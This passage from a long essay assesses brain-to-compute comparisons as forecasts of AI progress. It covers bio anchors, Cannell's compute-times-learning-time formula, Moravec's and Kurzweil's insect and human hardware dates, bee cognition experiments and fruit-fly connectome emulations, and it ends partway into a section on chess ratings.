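Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of danger from advanced AI, objects to the whole approach. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that general intelligence will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy too differently. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, and that people find comparisons of computation more convincing only because they know less about computation than about energy.

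Yudkowsky gives the example of the difference in sequential speed between neurons and chips. Neurons are slow, so anything a brain does in a fraction of a second must take no more than about 100 steps in sequence, and the brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. A chip can perform billions of steps one after another. A fast sequential machine can simulate a slow parallel one, but the reverse isn't generally true, so some tasks that take the brain a vast number of operations might take a computer very few. Yudkowsky is confident that a mind as capable as a human's could run on less compute than the brain uses.

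In his view, the date depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute they need at each level of knowledge. Only available compute has a reliable graph, so even a precise estimate for the retina isn't enough to determine the date.

Open Philanthropy replied that Cotra's method sets a rough upper limit and doesn't depend on developers taking the route it describes. By the time somebody can afford a very wasteful way to build transformative AI, somebody will probably have built it that way or found a cheaper one. Open Philanthropy also rejected the comparison with watts. Power use would be worth studying too if AI had improved steadily as it rose and no better measure were available. Compute is worth studying because AI does improve when developers add more of it.

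Yudkowsky answered that the upper limit holds only if the wasteful method works at all. He suspected that the design of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level, even at the size of a brain. Models have since gone far beyond that level, although they also use training methods that GPT-3 lacked. He conceded some merit in the complaint that he couldn't call Cotra's estimate predictably too high and also deny that it set any upper limit.

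The 20-watt comparison is a strong argument against expecting a computer to think like a human once it reaches the brain's speed. It is a weaker argument against using that speed as an upper limit on the compute needed, because adding compute improves results in a way that adding watts doesn't. But an upper limit can only be used to estimate roughly the latest date AI will arrive.

Later revisions of Cotra's dates had little to do with brains. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, reports that by 2022 she had moved her own median to about 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043. The retrospective draws on a comparison by John Crox, who found that both forecasters were roughly right about spending and chip prices but greatly underestimated progress in algorithms. They expected better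 algorithms to make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, but the actual gain was about 200 percent. They therefore expected effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by these gains, to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it grew 10.7-fold.

Effective compute takes about 22 years to grow by a factor of a trillion at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, the date moved to 2030. The retrospective credits Cotra with correctly expecting smooth, measurable progress, and Yudkowsky with correctly expecting that her dates were too late, though the reason wasn't the new kind of AI he had in mind. The episode supports his point that forecasting requires knowing how fast methods improve, which can't be learned from the brain.

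### A yardstick for animals and machines

The strongest case for compute as a common yardstick comes from Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience. In 2022 he proposed that the intelligence of the best systems, biological or artificial, is roughly proportional to all the computing they do while learning:

**P = C × T**

C is the number of operations per cycle, and T is the number of cycles over which the system learns. This measure improves on Moravec's comparison because it accounts for learning, so a brain that develops for decades scores higher than an equally fast one that matures in weeks.

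Cannell's best evidence comes from comparing parts of brains with networks that do similar work. He estimated that CLIP, an image-recognition network from OpenAI, used about 10²¹ operations in training, the same as the visual cortex of an owl monkey. He judged CLIP's ability to be between that of a monkey's visual cortex and a human's. GPT-3 used 3 × 10²³ operations, and the language areas of the human brain used about 10²⁴. He considered their abilities comparable in grammar and much of meaning.

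He also argued that the human brain looks like an enlarged primate brain, and that our ancestors had too little time to evolve a fundamentally new design. If humans are cleverer than other primates mainly because they have bigger brains and longer childhoods, scale could plausibly matter as much for machines.

To test the idea, Cannell collected eight brains or parts of brains and nine artificial networks. These are his figures for the six whole brains. He multiplied synapses by learning time and by 100 operations per second, and rounded the results:

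| Brain | Synapses | Learning time (seconds) | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10⁴ | 10⁵ | 10¹¹ |
| Honey bee | 10⁹ | 10⁶ | 10¹⁷ |
| Lizard | 10¹⁰ | 10⁷ | 10¹⁹ |
| Cat | 1.2 × 10¹² | 2 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10¹² | 10⁸ | 2 × 10²² |
| Human | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁹ | 10²⁵ |

Nobody measured the intelligence of these animals, though the order looks right. Cannell suggested imagining a committee of experts that would score them, then ranked them himself and called the ranking obvious. He also chose the examples and added the comparison with a Minecraft-playing network in a later edit.

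Even if his ranking is correct, it doesn't support his formula over simpler ones. Ranking the animals by synapses alone, or by learning time alone, gives the same order. To support the formula, he would need animals that the three measures rank differently.

The long-finned pilot whale may be a counterexample to Cannell's formula. It has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex by his figures, compared with 15 billion in the human cortex, and matures about 50 percent faster. If its neurons have as many synapses as ours and it learns for only half as long, its total is still about 1.2 times the human one. Cannell's explanation was that whales have less to learn from in the open ocean and little opportunity to use tools. That may be true, but it adds a factor that isn't in the formula.

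Machines are even harder to rank because, as Cannell admitted, most of the networks do such different things that comparing them directly is meaningless. He guessed that most people would put DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, level with a honey bee or perhaps a lizard. But he estimated that DQN used 25 times less compute than the bee and 2,500 times less than the lizard.

Comparing machines with humans also requires converting the brain's synaptic operations into FLOP/s. Because neurons fire only about once a second on average, Cannell estimated that the human brain performs about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second, then treated these as equivalent to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Without that hundredfold adjustment, a human lifetime of learning would take less compute than training GPT-3.

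His formula applies only to successful systems with sufficiently good designs, so a system that uses a lot of compute to little effect isn't a counterexample. His table includes an extreme case, the computers that secured the cryptocurrency Ethereum until 2022. They learned nothing, although they performed the equivalent of about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, thousands of times his estimate for a human brain.

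Newer models make the proportional claim hard to defend. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 50 times Cannell's figure for a human, but it isn't 50 times as intelligent in any ordinary sense. This comparison doesn't contradict his more cautious claim, that compute limits what a well-designed system can learn. He expected enough compute for human-level AI to become available between 2026 and 2032 and put the chance of AGI by 2032 at 75 percent, though he acknowledged that AGI might also need new algorithms.

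### Did the hardware arrive?

Moravec predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS (100 trillion instructions per second) before 2030, and by one reasonable measure they have. In January 2025 Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, at a list price of $1,999. Its advertised peak is about 105 trillion 32-bit floating-point operations per second. Moravec also thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. US prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so the card meets that condition too, though its price excludes the rest of the computer.

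Moravec's instructions per second aren't equivalent to FLOPs per second, because he rated computers with benchmark programs that tested memory and other functions as well as arithmetic. A graphics card reaches its peak speed only when it applies the same arithmetic to many numbers at once. That suits edge detection, which processes every part of an image in the same way, but not every kind of program.

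Moravec encountered this problem himself in 1992, when he tried to run a robot's mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. The processors spent so long exchanging data that he never got more than about 40 MIPS from the machine, twice the speed of the computer on his desk.

A home computer's main processor is closer to the machines he had in mind. One with 16 cores, each completing four instructions per cycle at 5 billion cycles a second, would run at 320,000 MIPS, about 1/300 of his figure.

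Memory is further behind. Moravec thought a machine would need 100 million megabytes to match the brain, but the RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 3,000 times less. His rule of one megabyte per MIPS does not hold for graphics cards.

If the graphics card counts toward Moravec's forecast, he was right to expect computing to keep getting cheaper, even though, as he noted, there was worry in major newspapers at the time that progress in electronics might end within a decade. That doesn't confirm his conversion from brains to MIPS, because the card would have reached 100 trillion operations per second even if matching a brain took a thousand times more or less computing power.

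According to Yudkowsky, Moravec estimated in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that the brain performs 10 trillion operations per second, and predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed around 2010, bringing strong AI with them. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but strong AI had not arrived by 2010.

These disappointments don't refute the conversion either. No program on a single graphics card matches the full range of human behaviour, but the cause could be inadequate compute, memory or software, so anyone who believes in the figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second can still attribute the failure to software. A program that did match that range would show that the figure is enough.

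## Insect brains and the machines that should have matched them

Insects are a better test of brain-based estimates than humans are, because their brains are so small that ordinary computers overtook them years ago by every conversion described so far. If compute measured intelligence, someone should have built a machine by now that can do what an insect does.

### A date that passed

By Moravec's conversion, matching a housefly's brain takes 100 MIPS, and matching a honeybee's, which has about a million neurons, takes 1,000 MIPS. Moravec (1998) reported in *Power and Presence*, a chapter of his book on robots, that personal computers passed 100 MIPS in 1997. AI programs had 1,000 MIPS available by 2000, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI's Sudden Boil*.

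Moravec thought the machines of the time were keeping up with insects. He rated Navlab, a self-driving van that followed roads using about 100 MIPS, as equal to a housefly in mental power. But he used "insect" loosely. He also called the 1-MIPS computers of 1960 to 1990 insect-like, although by his own conversion 1 MIPS is equivalent to only 1,000 neurons, and a newly hatched fruit-fly larva has 3,000.

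Kurzweil reached a similar date from higher numbers. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) gives each neuron 1,000 connections and each connection 200 calculations a second. A housefly's 100,000 neurons would then perform 2 × 10¹⁰ calculations a second, a millionth of his figure for a human. A well-known chart of his forecasts has a $1,000 computer reaching insect level in 2001, 22 years before his date for the human brain. A millionfold increase takes 20 doublings, so that interval fits his view that computing power per dollar was doubling about once a year.

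Filip Piekniewski, an AI researcher who writes a sceptical blog, argued in *Singularity missed* (2024) that machines had not matched insects by the date Kurzweil's curve predicted. A bee can fly for miles through unfamiliar country, recognise a particular kind of flower, collect nectar and find its way home without GPS, and it does this many times a day. A military machine with an insect's abilities should be able to carry a grenade for miles, pick out an enemy target, drop the grenade and fly back. Ukraine had drones that did this, but people flew them by remote control. Piekniewski concluded that the curve was at least 23 years off and that nobody should expect human-like intelligence before the late 2040s.

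The 23-year gap runs from 2001 to 2024. A bee has ten times as many neurons as a housefly, so the same curve would place it about three years later and reduce the gap to about 20 years.

The drone is an imperfect example because an army may keep a pilot in control so that a person chooses whom to kill, and because a soldier who hides is a harder target than a flower that evolved to attract bees. Machines have also been able to fly long distances without a pilot for decades. Moravec gave cruise missiles as an example of what image-following programs could do with about 10 MIPS. But a cruise missile follows a planned route to a planned target, while a bee finds new flowers, remembers where they are and returns home.

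### What a bee does with a million neurons

A foraging bee keeps track of the direction and distance it has flown, so it can head straight home after a winding search. It gets its direction from the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky. In 2000 Mandyam Srinivasan and colleagues worked out how it measures distance. They trained bees to reach food through a narrow tunnel about 6 metres long, with patterned walls. A returning bee signals the distance to food by the length of its "waggle dance", and these bees danced as if they had flown roughly 200 metres. The walls were so close that the pattern swept past the bees' eyes much faster than open countryside would. Bees evidently judge distance by how much the image moves, which requires no map and very little calculation but makes them overestimate distance in a narrow tunnel.

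Bees can also learn things that have little to do with foraging. In 2004, Shaowu Zhang and colleagues built a maze in which a bee saw one picture, then flew on and chose among four others. The pictures showed star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes. For three days the bees found sugar water behind whichever picture was identical to the first, and each bee made about 80 rewarded visits. Then the researchers replaced the four choices with new pictures, so the bee had to pick one of the same kind as the first. The bees chose correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing. They had done no better with identical pictures, possibly because the pictures looked so small from where the bees chose. Each probably appeared to them at a resolution of about 20 by 20 pixels.

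Garcia, Dyer and Howard (2019) describe an experiment in which honeybees learned to add and subtract. A bee saw a card with several shapes on it, then chose between two other cards. If the shapes were blue, the right answer was the card with one more shape, and if they were yellow, the card with one fewer. Right answers earned sugar water and wrong ones a bitter liquid. After 100 trials, the bees were right about 60 to 75 percent of the time, including on a starting number that they hadn't met in training. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the bees were far from reliable at arithmetic, but the task does require a bee to remember a number, read a colour as an instruction and combine the two.

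Moravec wrote that insects seem to be hardwired from birth, with each neuron having a special role. These results suggest that he underestimated how much they learn. Much of that learning depends on the mushroom bodies, a pair of structures that make up about a third of a bee's brain. Their wiring is also less fixed than that of other regions. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* found that one fruit fly had almost twice as many of the most common type of mushroom body neuron as another. Navigation relies more on the central complex, in the middle of the brain. As the insect turns, a patch of activity there moves around a ring of neurons like a compass needle.

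Bees also make their problems easier by moving. Researchers at Sheffield built a computer model of a bee's brain and found that the way a bee flies past a pattern shapes the signals its brain receives. According to the University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI*, this lets very few neurons recognise complex patterns. A count of the brain's operations leaves out what the bee's movement contributes.

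Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven argued from such findings in *Are Bigger Brains Better?* (2009) that counting, attention and sorting things into categories may need only very small circuits. Bigger brains are partly a result of bigger bodies, and much of the extra tissue repeats existing circuits. This repetition allows sharper senses, more detail and more memory, but Chittka and Niven doubted that it often produces new kinds of ability. An animal's abilities depend more on how its neurons are connected than on the size of its brain.

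If they are right, a tenfold increase in neurons doesn't produce the same increase in intelligence everywhere, so compute fails the requirement of constant meaning even among animals. Size can still matter on their account, since more memory and finer perception are useful and may add up to a great deal. Their argument mainly undermines ranking animals by brain size and inferring from the ranking what each should be able to do.

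### Could the conversion be wrong?

The easiest way to defend Kurzweil's curve is to say that an insect's brain does more computing than he assumed, so his insect date was too early. Enough estimates now exist to test this. Carlsmith's method for estimating the human brain's computation also works for a bee, if bee neurons are similar to ours. It multiplies the number of synapses by how often each passes on a spike and by the operations needed to model that event, then adds the operations needed to decide when each neuron fires. A honeybee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses. The table compares the results with the peak speed of the RTX 5090 graphics card.

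| Conversion | Operations per second for a honeybee | Honeybees per graphics card |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10⁹ | 105,000 |
| Carlsmith's method, middle values | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 8,000 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10¹¹ | 500 |
| Carlsmith's method, highest values | 1.1 × 10¹² | 95 |

Real programs don't reach the card's peak speed, but a tenth of that speed would still be enough for nine bees, even in the least favourable row. The figure in that row is only 5.5 times Kurzweil's. At the recent rate of improvement in AI chips, the same money buys 5.5 times as much computing after about four years. A wrong conversion could therefore explain a few of Piekniewski's missing years, but only an error far outside Carlsmith's range could explain all of them.

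The conversion might also be wrong in the other direction. We can compare the bees in Zhang's maze with a neural network by compute because their task resembles one that AI researchers study, called few-shot classification, in which a program sorts pictures into categories after seeing only a few examples of each. A network that Lee and colleagues published in 2019 correctly sorted 72.8 percent of small pictures into five categories after seeing one example of each. The bees were right 60 percent of the time with four choices, which corresponds to roughly 55 percent with five.

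The network needs about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP to classify a picture. A rough figure for the bee takes three steps:

1. By the middle values of Carlsmith's method, the whole brain performs about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.
2. If only the mushroom bodies work on the task, about a third of that counts, or 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s.
3. If a bee takes five seconds to decide, it spends 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP on each choice.

The bee therefore seems to use 1,000 times as much compute as the network but score lower. However, the five seconds are a guess, and Carlsmith's range is wide enough to remove most of the difference. The network was also built for this one task, while a bee uses the same neurons to judge distance and detect movement. The bee may also sometimes recognise the right picture but fly elsewhere.

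The calculation also leaves out training, where the bee has the advantage. The network first learned from tens of thousands of labelled pictures, while each bee had about 80 rewarded visits. Those visits taught the bees only to match identical pictures, and they sorted pictures by category without being taught to.

This comparison mattered for forecasts because Cotra's model assumes that AI needs about as much compute as a brain to do comparable work. Reducing that requirement by a factor of 1,000 moves the model's median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2035. The comparison's author thought the evidence justified moving it only to about 2045. One reader guessed that a fair factor for AI doing broad human work was closer to 20, since that work requires much more general ability than classifying images.

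I think the factor of 1,000 reflects the task more than it reflects bees. A computer operation seems to accomplish much more than a bee's when the task is sorting small pictures. Nobody can calculate the equivalent ratio for foraging, because that would require a machine that does the whole job. A single conversion from neurons to operations can't be right for both tasks.

### Bodies, sensors and effort

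In *How Smart Can an Apple IIe Be?*, Wiley (2008) compared insects with his desktop computer. He found estimates of an insect's or spider's computing power ranging from about 100 to 100,000 MIPS and rated his computer at 10,000 MIPS, yet it did nothing that resembled insect behaviour. He considered whether computers were intelligent enough to be insects and only lacked suitable bodies. He granted that no robot came close to a fly's body, with its tens of thousands of sensors for pressure, temperature and chemicals, but he doubted that anyone could have programmed even a perfect robotic housefly with a 2008 processor. A program with an insect's intelligence could also show it without a physical body, by controlling a simulated insect in a virtual world.

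Researchers have since built the virtual bodies. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a simulated fruit fly that walks, flies along complicated paths and uses its eyes to steer. A neural network trained to imitate recordings of real flies controls it. Programs therefore no longer lack a body, and they can move like insects in simulation, but choosing where to go, and why, is a separate problem.

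Real drones have also improved. In 2024 researchers at Delft University of Technology described a 56-gram drone whose navigation they modelled on insects. On the way out, it stored heavily compressed views, spaced as far apart as its distance measurements allowed. On the way back, it estimated its movement from one stored view to the next, then compared what it saw with the stored view to correct its errors. The drone retraced routes of up to 100 metres using less than 20 bytes of memory per metre, or under 2 kilobytes in total. By Moravec's rule of one byte per synapse, a honeybee's brain holds about a gigabyte. In April 2025 a drone built by another Delft team beat champion human pilots in a race in Abu Dhabi, steering itself with a single camera and an onboard computer.

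Companies have tried to sell the same idea. Fortune (2022) reported that Opteran, a British firm, had programmed a system based on the bee's brain directly into chips that help robots and drones navigate. James Marshall, a co-founder, said that bees need far fewer examples to learn than a typical neural network and seem less likely to fail in unusual situations. He has a commercial interest in both claims, but Zhang's experiment supports the first.

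These machines weaken Piekniewski's claim that nothing has insect-like abilities, since bees also follow routes and fly fast through obstacles. But the Delft drone retraced a route it had just flown, and the racing drone flew a course marked by gates. A bee also finds food that nobody has marked, decides which flowers are worth visiting, and keeps working in wind and changing light for weeks. No robot in the published literature seems to do all of this.

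The remaining excuse is that too little effort has gone into the problem. Nobody has spent $500 million, roughly the cost of training Grok 4, on training an artificial bee, because a chatbot earns more money. Piekniewski's choice of a military drone partly answers this, since armies at war have good reason to pay for a drone that can navigate on its own when the enemy jams its radio link. Even so, lack of effort probably explains some of the delay. This is a further problem for compute as a measure of progress, because total compute may grow rapidly while the part spent on a particular ability hardly grows.

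That leaves missing software, which was Wiley's explanation. He also predicted that brain-based estimates would prove too high. Evolution improves what already exists and can't easily start again, so brains may be full of wasteful methods that an engineer would replace. He thought that once people understood the methods, they would find that much older computers could have run them. The Delft drone's 2 kilobytes are a small example. Kurzweil himself called sufficient hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and thought the software even more important. He hoped to obtain it by copying the brain.

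### Copying an insect's wiring

The first nervous system researchers tried to copy was that of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. By Moravec's conversion, the worm needs 0.3 MIPS, and he rated Apple's original Macintosh of 1984 at 0.5. By that measure, a home computer could have simulated the worm before anyone had its wiring diagram. Models now reproduce some of the worm's movements, but none seems to reproduce its full behaviour. More compute wouldn't solve this, because researchers don't know how strongly each connection acts or how the neurons respond.

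The fruit fly offers a much larger test. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents the connectome of a whole female fly brain, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. Software traced the neurons through electron-microscope images of thin slices of the brain, and scientists and volunteers around the world corrected its mistakes. Some papers give fewer than 130,000 neurons because they used an earlier version of the map, which lacked many of the light-sensing cells in the eyes.

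In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned an earlier version of this map into a working model. Each simulated neuron adds up the signals it receives, gradually loses charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. The map determines how strongly one neuron affects another, and a prediction of each neuron's chemical signal determines whether it excites or inhibits others. They had to tune only one number, the strength of a single synapse.

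The researchers tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons made the motor neuron for this movement fire in every simulation. After the researchers randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the fly's wiring.

They then predicted whether activating each of 106 types of neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis, and tested the predictions by using light to activate the same types in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would cause extension, and 10 did. Of the other 95 types, 4 also caused it. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, but it missed 4 of the 14 that caused extension.

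The model's mistakes showed what a wiring diagram leaves out. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, whereas real neurons often fire at rest. Inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect in the model, which may be why it missed one cell type known to trigger feeding. Another cell type seems to depend on neuropeptides, chemicals that can change how other neurons behave but whose effects don't appear in a map of synapses.

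Shuffling the connections destroyed the behaviour while leaving the number of neurons the same, which is strong evidence that structural organisation matters. But the evidence covers only a few reflexes. Feeding was a good behaviour to model because biologists already knew which neurons detect sugar and which move the proboscis. The model doesn't simulate learning, hunger or the decision to look for food.

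### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, cleaned dust off its antennae and ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported Eon's claim that it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a body. According to Carboncopies, a group that promotes research on brain emulation, Eon's chief executive then appeared to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

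Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), supports a much smaller claim. The team combined existing models. Shiu, who now works at Eon, supplied the brain model, and the body came from NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the virtual senses to the brain model, and the activity of a few chosen neurons steers the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body.

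Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs, and the brain model only influences when and where the simulated fly goes. The team chose by hand how strongly a neuron's activity affects speed or turning. Eon calls the fly's vision somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects behaviour. Learning, hormones and inner states such as hunger are largely missing, and Eon warns against taking the simulated fly as proof that wiring alone can produce everything a real fly does. In The Transmitter's article *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu said the simulated fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

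Two weeks after the video, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington showed in *The digital sphinx* that realistic walking is weak evidence that a virtual fly has an accurate model of a fly's brain. They connected the roundworm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly and fed signals from the fly's 148 body sensors into the worm's sensory neurons at random. Then they used reinforcement learning to train an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The fly walked realistically, even though worms have no legs and a fly's legs use more motor neurons than the worm has neurons in total.

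Training changed only the added network, not the worm's connections. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain. They describe the result as biologically meaningless, as they intended. The journal *eLife* judged the evidence for their basic point solid but said more extensive analyses would strengthen it.

The brain model in Eon's fly at least helps to determine when the fly turns, eats or cleans itself, so the sphinx doesn't show that the model contributes nothing. Shiu and colleagues had already shown that the feeding circuit depends on the real connections. The obvious test is to shuffle the connections in the embodied fly and see which behaviours remain. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia campus, told The Transmitter that Eon hadn't published enough detail for anyone to know whether its model was more accurate than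 a random network.

Better maps will fill some of the gaps. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes a male fly connectome that covers the whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord that controls the legs and wings. But no complete emulation of a fly exists yet, and the items on Eon's list of missing parts are mostly biological facts that nobody has measured and that a faster computer wouldn't supply.

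### Proofs before foraging

Machines have not acquired abilities in the order suggested by a curve that ranks animals by brain size, which would be first an insect's, then a mouse's and finally a human's. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. According to Moravec, it ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, which by his conversion has half the computing power of a housefly. The proof took about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ instructions, as many as he estimates a human brain performs in a second and a half. Thirty years later, AI systems can solve research-level mathematics problems, but no robot described so far can do everything a bee does in an ordinary day.

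Moravec explained this order by picturing human abilities as a landscape and computing power as water slowly flooding it. Arithmetic and memorising lie in the lowlands, chess and proving theorems in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks. The abilities on the peaks have been evolving for so long that people find them easy, whereas arithmetic is recent and people do it very badly. Moravec estimated that people do general calculations at less than one instruction per second, though he put the brain as a whole at 100 trillion.

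The amount of brain people use for a task is a poor guide to how much compute a machine needs for it. A computer can skip almost all of the work a human brain does to add numbers, because the brain does arithmetic very inefficiently. There may be no such shortcut for crossing a rocky beach, because evolution has refined the circuits people use for that over hundreds of millions of years.

The landscape describes the order of events better than the brain-size curve does, but not perfectly. Computers now hold long, fluent conversations, which are at least part of the social interaction that Moravec placed among the peaks. Training in simulation has also taught machines to run and fly more readily than to do everything a bee does when it forages. Text and mathematics may have come early partly because they are convenient for training. The internet is full of examples, and a computer can check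 many proofs in seconds, while training a drone through real crashes is slow and expensive.

The brain-size curve is still defensible if it predicts only when enough hardware for everything a given brain does will be affordable, not which tasks computers will do first. A computer with a housefly's power can then prove a theorem without contradicting the curve, because the theorem happens to need little compute. But this version no longer measures progress in intelligence. By its estimate, enough hardware for a bee's brain has been affordable for about two decades, and for years of that time machines lacked the bee's abilities.

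Piekniewski's forecast has the same weakness as the chart he criticises. He takes Kurzweil's date for a human brain, around 2023, and adds the 23-year delay he found for insects, which gives 2046. This works only if machines must reach insect level before they can approach human level, and if the delay is the same for both. A machine could surpass people at mathematics, programming and most office work while remaining worse than bees at finding flowers. Piekniewski grants Kurzweil the curve for the sake of argument, so the insect delay counts against Kurzweil, but it doesn't provide a new date for human-level machines.

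If human-like intelligence has to include skilful movement through the physical world, the late 2040s may still be a reasonable guess for when machines will achieve it. In 1998 Moravec expected machines to match even the hardest human abilities within half a century, by 2048. The two forecasts nearly agree, although Moravec was optimistic about compute and Piekniewski thinks comparing brains with computers is probably a mistake.

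## Chess, speech and vision before large language models

Moravec was optimistic about compute partly because of how he interpreted AI's history. In his 1998 article on brains and hardware, he argued that AI programs improve as quickly as the machines available to researchers. If he was right, the field's slow start was no reason to expect slow progress later, because most researchers had gone thirty years without faster machines.

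### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

In the 1950s the few AI centres had the largest computers available, which ran at a good fraction of 1 MIPS. Then funding shrank while the number of researchers grew, so laboratories used falling prices to buy cheaper machines instead of faster ones. In the 1970s most of them used the PDP-10, which ran at just under 1 MIPS. A 1 MIPS machine cost about $100,000 in the early 1980s, $10,000 by the middle of the decade and $1,000 in 1990. Moravec estimated that computers became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a single AI program hardly changed. After 1990 the power available to a program doubled about once a year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

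Machine perception and robot navigation improved as computers became more powerful. With 10 MIPS, programs could read most printed text, using hand-built detectors for parts of letters. With 100 MIPS, they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In 1992 a group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx II, which had a vocabulary of several thousand words and recognised continuous speech from any English speaker. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special circuitry. In the 1980s mobile robots couldn't reliably cross a room, but a decade later they were driving across the country.

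The timing fits Moravec's claim, but the data and methods also changed in those years. Sphinx II had learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers, and those recordings were as new as the hardware. Moravec observed that hand-written programs work best at 1 MIPS, while at 100 MIPS a program has so many adjustable numbers that learning sets them better than a programmer can.

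His stronger evidence comes from tasks that machines could already do, but too slowly to be useful. Programs that found three-dimensional objects in a cluttered scene took about an hour at 10 MIPS. At 10,000 MIPS the same work would take about four seconds, which is fast enough for a robot, and the improvement would clearly come from compute because it requires no new idea.

### Whose computer sets the pace?

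The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on the article, asked which researcher's computer mattered. If it was the typical researcher's, funders could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing the rest. If it was the fastest one in the field, Moravec had to show that nobody in AI had much more than 1 MIPS before 1990, but Hanson thought some had used Connection Machines by then.

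Moravec replied that AI researchers had never had the money for a supercomputer, and that most supercomputers were used to design nuclear weapons or break codes. Researchers had tried to build cheap special-purpose machines instead, but these took about five years to become usable, and by then ordinary computers offered the same power for less. The Connection Machines in AI laboratories got very little use. Moravec's answer is plausible, and he was there, but he offered no records of what computers the best-equipped groups had.

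Moravec used a simple model to answer the suggestion about firing people. It assumes that a researcher and a 100-MIPS workstation each cost $100,000 a year, that the price of computing halves every year, and that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, a million times what the workstation provides. Reaching that level takes 20 doublings of computing power, so 1,000 researchers with workstations would have the hardware in year 20. If funders kept only ten researchers and gave each a $10 million supercomputer, they would have it in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in that time, because many discoveries depend on luck and a larger group would have more chances to make them.

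That concession weakens his original claim. If ten researchers with fast machines could fail where a thousand with slower ones would succeed, progress depends on the number of researchers as well as their hardware. Hanson pointed out that a complete model would need a production function, a formula that gives the rate of successful experiments for any combination of MIPS and researchers. If extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of people. Moravec ended up claiming only that compute was the pacing factor "under current circumstances". This is easier to defend, but it means only that compute was the scarcest ingredient at the time.

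Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of examples. Many AI researchers had long avoided chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition because they thought computing power was the bottleneck. They instead chose problems they thought were limited by a program's knowledge. Faster machines could therefore have driven progress in all of Moravec's examples without doing much for the rest of AI.

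Moravec thought these researchers had misjudged their problems. He believed that most human intelligence is unconscious, and that reproducing it would take trillions of operations per second as well as terabytes of knowledge. Hanson asked whether programs would acquire that knowledge as quickly as hardware improved. Moravec didn't answer directly, but he hoped a commercial robot industry would pay for gathering the data.

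Large language models have since shown that a program can acquire a great deal of knowledge through training, which takes compute, and not only from people entering it by hand. Training them also required large amounts of text from the internet, which faster chips could not provide. Moravec was right that limited computing power was holding back the "knowledge" problems, though it was not the only constraint, as Hanson argued.

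Another commentator, Włodzisław Duch, offered Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s as a counterexample. The project had emphasised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, and in his opinion not much came of it. Duch considered both speed and the right structure necessary. Moravec answered that a mouse can't achieve human intelligence even though its brain is only 1,000 times smaller than a human's, and that AI's computers had fallen short by a factor of a hundred million. His answer is a good reason to think that too little compute can make success impossible, but it doesn't explain why a project with plenty of speed for its time should fail.

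### Deep Blue and the price of a rating point

Chess allows a closer test, because players have numerical ratings and programs have played since the 1950s. The Elo system predicts a player's average score against an opponent, counting a draw as half a point:

**expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))**

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50 percent, and a 200-point lead raises the leader's to 76 percent.

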